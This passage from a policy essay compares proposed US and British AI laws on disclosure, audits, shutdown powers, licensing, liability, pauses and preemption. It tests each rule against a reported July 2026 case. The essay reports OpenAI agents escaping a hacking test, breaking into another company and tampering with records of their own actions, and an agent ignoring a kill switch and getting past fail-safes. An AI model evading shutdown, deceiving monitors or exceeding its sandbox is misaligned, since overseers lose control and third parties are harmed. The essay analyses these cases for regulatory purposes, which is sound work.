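| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (H.R. 10538 and S. 5493) | Pause, then a permanent ban | Introduced September 2026, not enacted |
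| British superintelligence bill | Ban | Introduced 8 September 2026, second reading set for 13 November, opposed by the government |

The federal bills will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their supporters will have to reintroduce them. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists that bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The bill's Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, told Saxena in September that he hoped for a hearing in November and perhaps a floor vote in December as part of a larger package.

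**Disclosure.** The two state laws and the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, rest only on the premise that some models may be dangerous, so they can apply before anyone settles whether AI has goals. The bill would give developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. It would also require large developers to send the government a summary, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. These duties are easy to repeal, and on their own they don't stop a company from doing anything.

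**Audits.** The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to pay for a yearly audit of whether they follow their own frameworks. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also need a licensed outside body to assess whether their frameworks are good enough, at least every six months. The government would receive each assessment at the same time as the company. This improves on the White House accord, under which the auditor reports to the company's own board.

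The standard for the assessment is less cautious than it looks. A model passes if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. The assessor therefore needs a probability that nobody can reliably estimate, and a company that promises cures for most diseases could justify a great deal of risk, as Jones's calculations showed. People could sue an assessor over a catastrophe only for wilful misconduct, not for carelessness, although the government could revoke a careless assessor's licence.

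**Shutdown.** The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the other bill of 23 July, deals with agency more directly. It describes loss of control, without mentioning consciousness, as a system pursuing a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended. Companies would have to be able to stop an AI system, or cut off particular users, if it took over $100 million of computing to develop and earns them at least $500 million a year. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to do so, but only after determining that an incident has already occurred.

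The FRONTIER Act would allow an order earlier. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of over $1 billion in damage. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days at most, and a final one after 90 unless the Secretary made a new finding. These time limits address the worry that governments would keep emergency powers in force out of habit. The Act does less to address the worry about abuse, because a company generally couldn't challenge a provisional order in court until the Secretary issued a final one.

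A shutdown is one of the easier measures to undo. The Kill Switch Act would require the company to keep the stored model, and regulators would have to consider letting dependent services move to an older version. Making sure a shutdown works is a harder technical problem. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill* reports that one OpenAI agent failed to respond to a "kill switch", got past several fail-safes and stopped only when someone intervened manually. The Kill Switch Act provides for inspections after an order, but doesn't itself require companies to rehearse a shutdown beforehand.

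**Licences.** Requiring a licence before training could prevent a dangerous system from being built, whereas requiring one only before release would leave the company free to run the system internally. U.S. Senate bill S. 2938 also applies at release, but it is weaker than a licence. It would fine a developer at least $1 million a day for releasing an advanced system without joining a federal evaluation programme, but the developer would not have to pass the evaluation. President Trump has ruled out compulsory licensing before release in an executive order, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

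Anthropic has proposed a middle course in a draft bill. An independent evaluator would report an imminent catastrophe to the Commerce Department, which would have to persuade a federal judge to block the model. Tom's Hardware notes that no other federal body could stop a release. Requiring a judge's approval is a good safeguard against a vindictive official, but the bill puts the burden of proof on the government, the reverse of what Wingspread recommends.

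Under **strict liability**, a company pays for harm its AI system causes, even if nobody can show that the company was careless. The rule can apply whether or not AI systems are agents, because the company cannot avoid liability by arguing that the AI decided to act as it did. The company pays only after the harm occurs, but the prospect of paying may change what it does beforehand.

A company can't pay for a catastrophe that bankrupts it. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil suggests charging the company for that risk when a smaller accident reveals it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a careless practice has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a $10 million accident and a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The catastrophe adds $1 million to the expected harm. If courts add $100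 million in punitive damages whenever the smaller accident happens, the company's expected payments also rise by $1 million. But a jury would have to estimate the chance of the catastrophe, and American courts rarely allow punitive damages to reach ten times the compensation, as they would in this example.

**A pause and a ban.** A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go furthest. According to The Standard, it would create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence and stop developers from training or modifying any system above 10<sup>25</sup> operations until the department was fully staffed and had made its rules. The department would adjust that threshold every year. The pause has no end date, so an administration that disliked AI could prolong it by leaving posts empty. People who recklessly broke some of the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years.

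The ban that follows depends heavily on its definition of superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, includes systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. The Standard describes the House bill as covering AI that *surpasses* human abilities across *most* fields. A prosecutor could argue that the best models of 2026 already meet the first definition, but would find it much harder to prove that they meet the second. Both versions also cover a system able to disempower humanity, a criterion that assumes no more about the system's mind than ControlAI's draft does. Congress could repeal the ban, but researchers who had moved abroad might not come back.

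### Why Britain refused

More than 70 members of the British Parliament, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support Sobel's bill and to seek a treaty during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government does not consider the bill the right approach. Without government support, the bill will probably fail, since a date for a second reading doesn't guarantee a debate. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that bills from individual members very rarely become law because Parliament gives them so little time.

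The government set out its general position in November 2025, when Baroness Lloyd of Effra told the Lords that the possibility of superintelligence must be taken seriously, but that existing rules already regulated AI in Britain. Most of those rules apply to what people do with a product, so her answer is fair for a bank that uses AI to refuse loans but poor for a model still in training. The government may partly agree, since Figueiredo (2026) reports in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that it is exploring narrower measures against threats to national security. One lawmaker, writing for PoliticsHome, has proposed amending a cybersecurity bill to include a power to shut down dangerous AI.

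A British ban would in any case not apply to American or Chinese laboratories. On 21 September the EU, Singapore and 19 other countries called for a possible international institution to set standards, allow verification and convene governments when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* reports that neither the United States nor China joined them.

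### Federal or state law in the United States

The American bills have stalled partly over *preemption*, the power of federal law to override state law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill, and a later attempt to add preemption to the annual defence bill failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, tried again in June 2026 with a draft that would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build models. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes the draft as reigniting the fight between the states and the administration.

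Supporters of preemption have a reasonable case for models in particular, because a company usually trains a model once for the whole country, so the strictest state in effect decides for all the others. Anthropic has accepted narrow preemption in exchange for a strong national standard. But thezvi, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, says the company's own draft did not contain such a standard. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls the June draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety, but thinks its preemption would make the draft do more harm than good.

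The FRONTIER Act, which grew out of that draft, has a narrower clause that would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports. States could still protect children and regulate how people use AI. *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, lists the California and New York laws, and a similar one in Illinois, as targets. Unlike the three-year freeze, this clause has no expiry date.

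For some months after the Act passed, developers could have fewer enforceable duties than they have now. The clause on state law has no starting date, so it would presumably apply at once, but large developers would have a year to publish their federal frameworks. The very largest would also have up to a year from the day the government licensed the first outside assessor to hire one. Congress could avoid this gap by keeping state laws in force until the federal duties apply.

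After the November elections, Trahan began to rework the bill and may proceed without Obernolte, who has not endorsed the changes. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the new version would override only weaker state laws and add audits for companies that use AI to build AI. The federal rules would then be a minimum, and states could correct weaknesses in them without waiting for Congress. That suits an early law, whose drafters should expect to have missed something. But companies would again face different rules in different states.

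Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, so if every member votes, they would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. A law that binds AI companies before 2029 therefore probably needs either Trump's signature or the votes of many Republicans.

### The July test under each rule

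Suppose a company is running an unreleased system, like the ones OpenAI was testing in July 2026, as a set of agents on hacking exercises. The agents begin to break into another company on 10 July, and monitoring raises an alert on 19 July. Suppose also that training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and that all the proposals had been fully in force since January.

| Rule | Would it cover the test? | When would it first matter? |
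|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Framework yes, incident report doubtful | Before the break-in |
| FRONTIER Act | Yes | Before the break-in, then a report by 22 July |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Probably not | If it did, a report by 3 August |
| S. 2938 | No | At release |
| Limit on autonomy | Only if it included internal use | When the company started the agents |
| Ban on a particular use | No | – |
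| Strict liability | Yes | In court, after the break-in |
| Sanders and Casar's pause | Training yes, testing unclear | Before training |
| ControlAI's draft, if the company were in Britain | Yes, because of the hacking skills | During training |

California's law was in force, so its gap is the most significant. As enacted in 2025, SB 53 treats loss of control as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt in this case. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring can also count, but only if it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour. OpenAI's agents tampered with records of their own actions in a test designed to measure hacking, not deceit, so lawyers could argue either way about whether the incident was reportable. The FRONTIER Act makes loss of control reportable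 whether or not anyone is hurt.

The Kill Switch Act would probably have failed in the July case, even though it seems made for such cases. Its definition of an incident excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". This exemption is reasonable because companies would test less if every simulated rebellion counted as an incident. But the July agents left the simulation. The government could argue that the test ended once they reached Hugging Face's servers, and OpenAI could reply that they were still working on their exercises. The bill also covers only technology that a company offers to others, which may exclude an unreleased model. Lawmakers could fix the first problem by ending the exemption as soon as a system touches anything outside the test.

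Even under the FRONTIER Act, the report would have come 12 days after the break-in began, if the 72-hour deadline ran from the alert. An emergency order would have required an imminent risk of catastrophe, which would have been hard to show for an attack on a platform that stores AI models. The Act would have had its best chance to help earlier, when an outside assessor with full access might have asked why the company had not switched on its monitoring for these tests. But an assessor who came every six months might never have looked at the tests.

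The pause and the British draft would have acted earliest, by stopping or restricting the training, but they would also have kept the model from everyone who might have used it safely. OpenAI's monitoring would have caught the activity in time. A duty to monitor such tests, and to check that they are cut off from the internet, might therefore have prevented it with a tiny fraction of the burden. None of these bills spells out that duty. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department could add it to the minimum requirements for safety frameworks, which would be due 180 days after the Act passed. If the threshold stayed at 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the duty would not apply to most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026.
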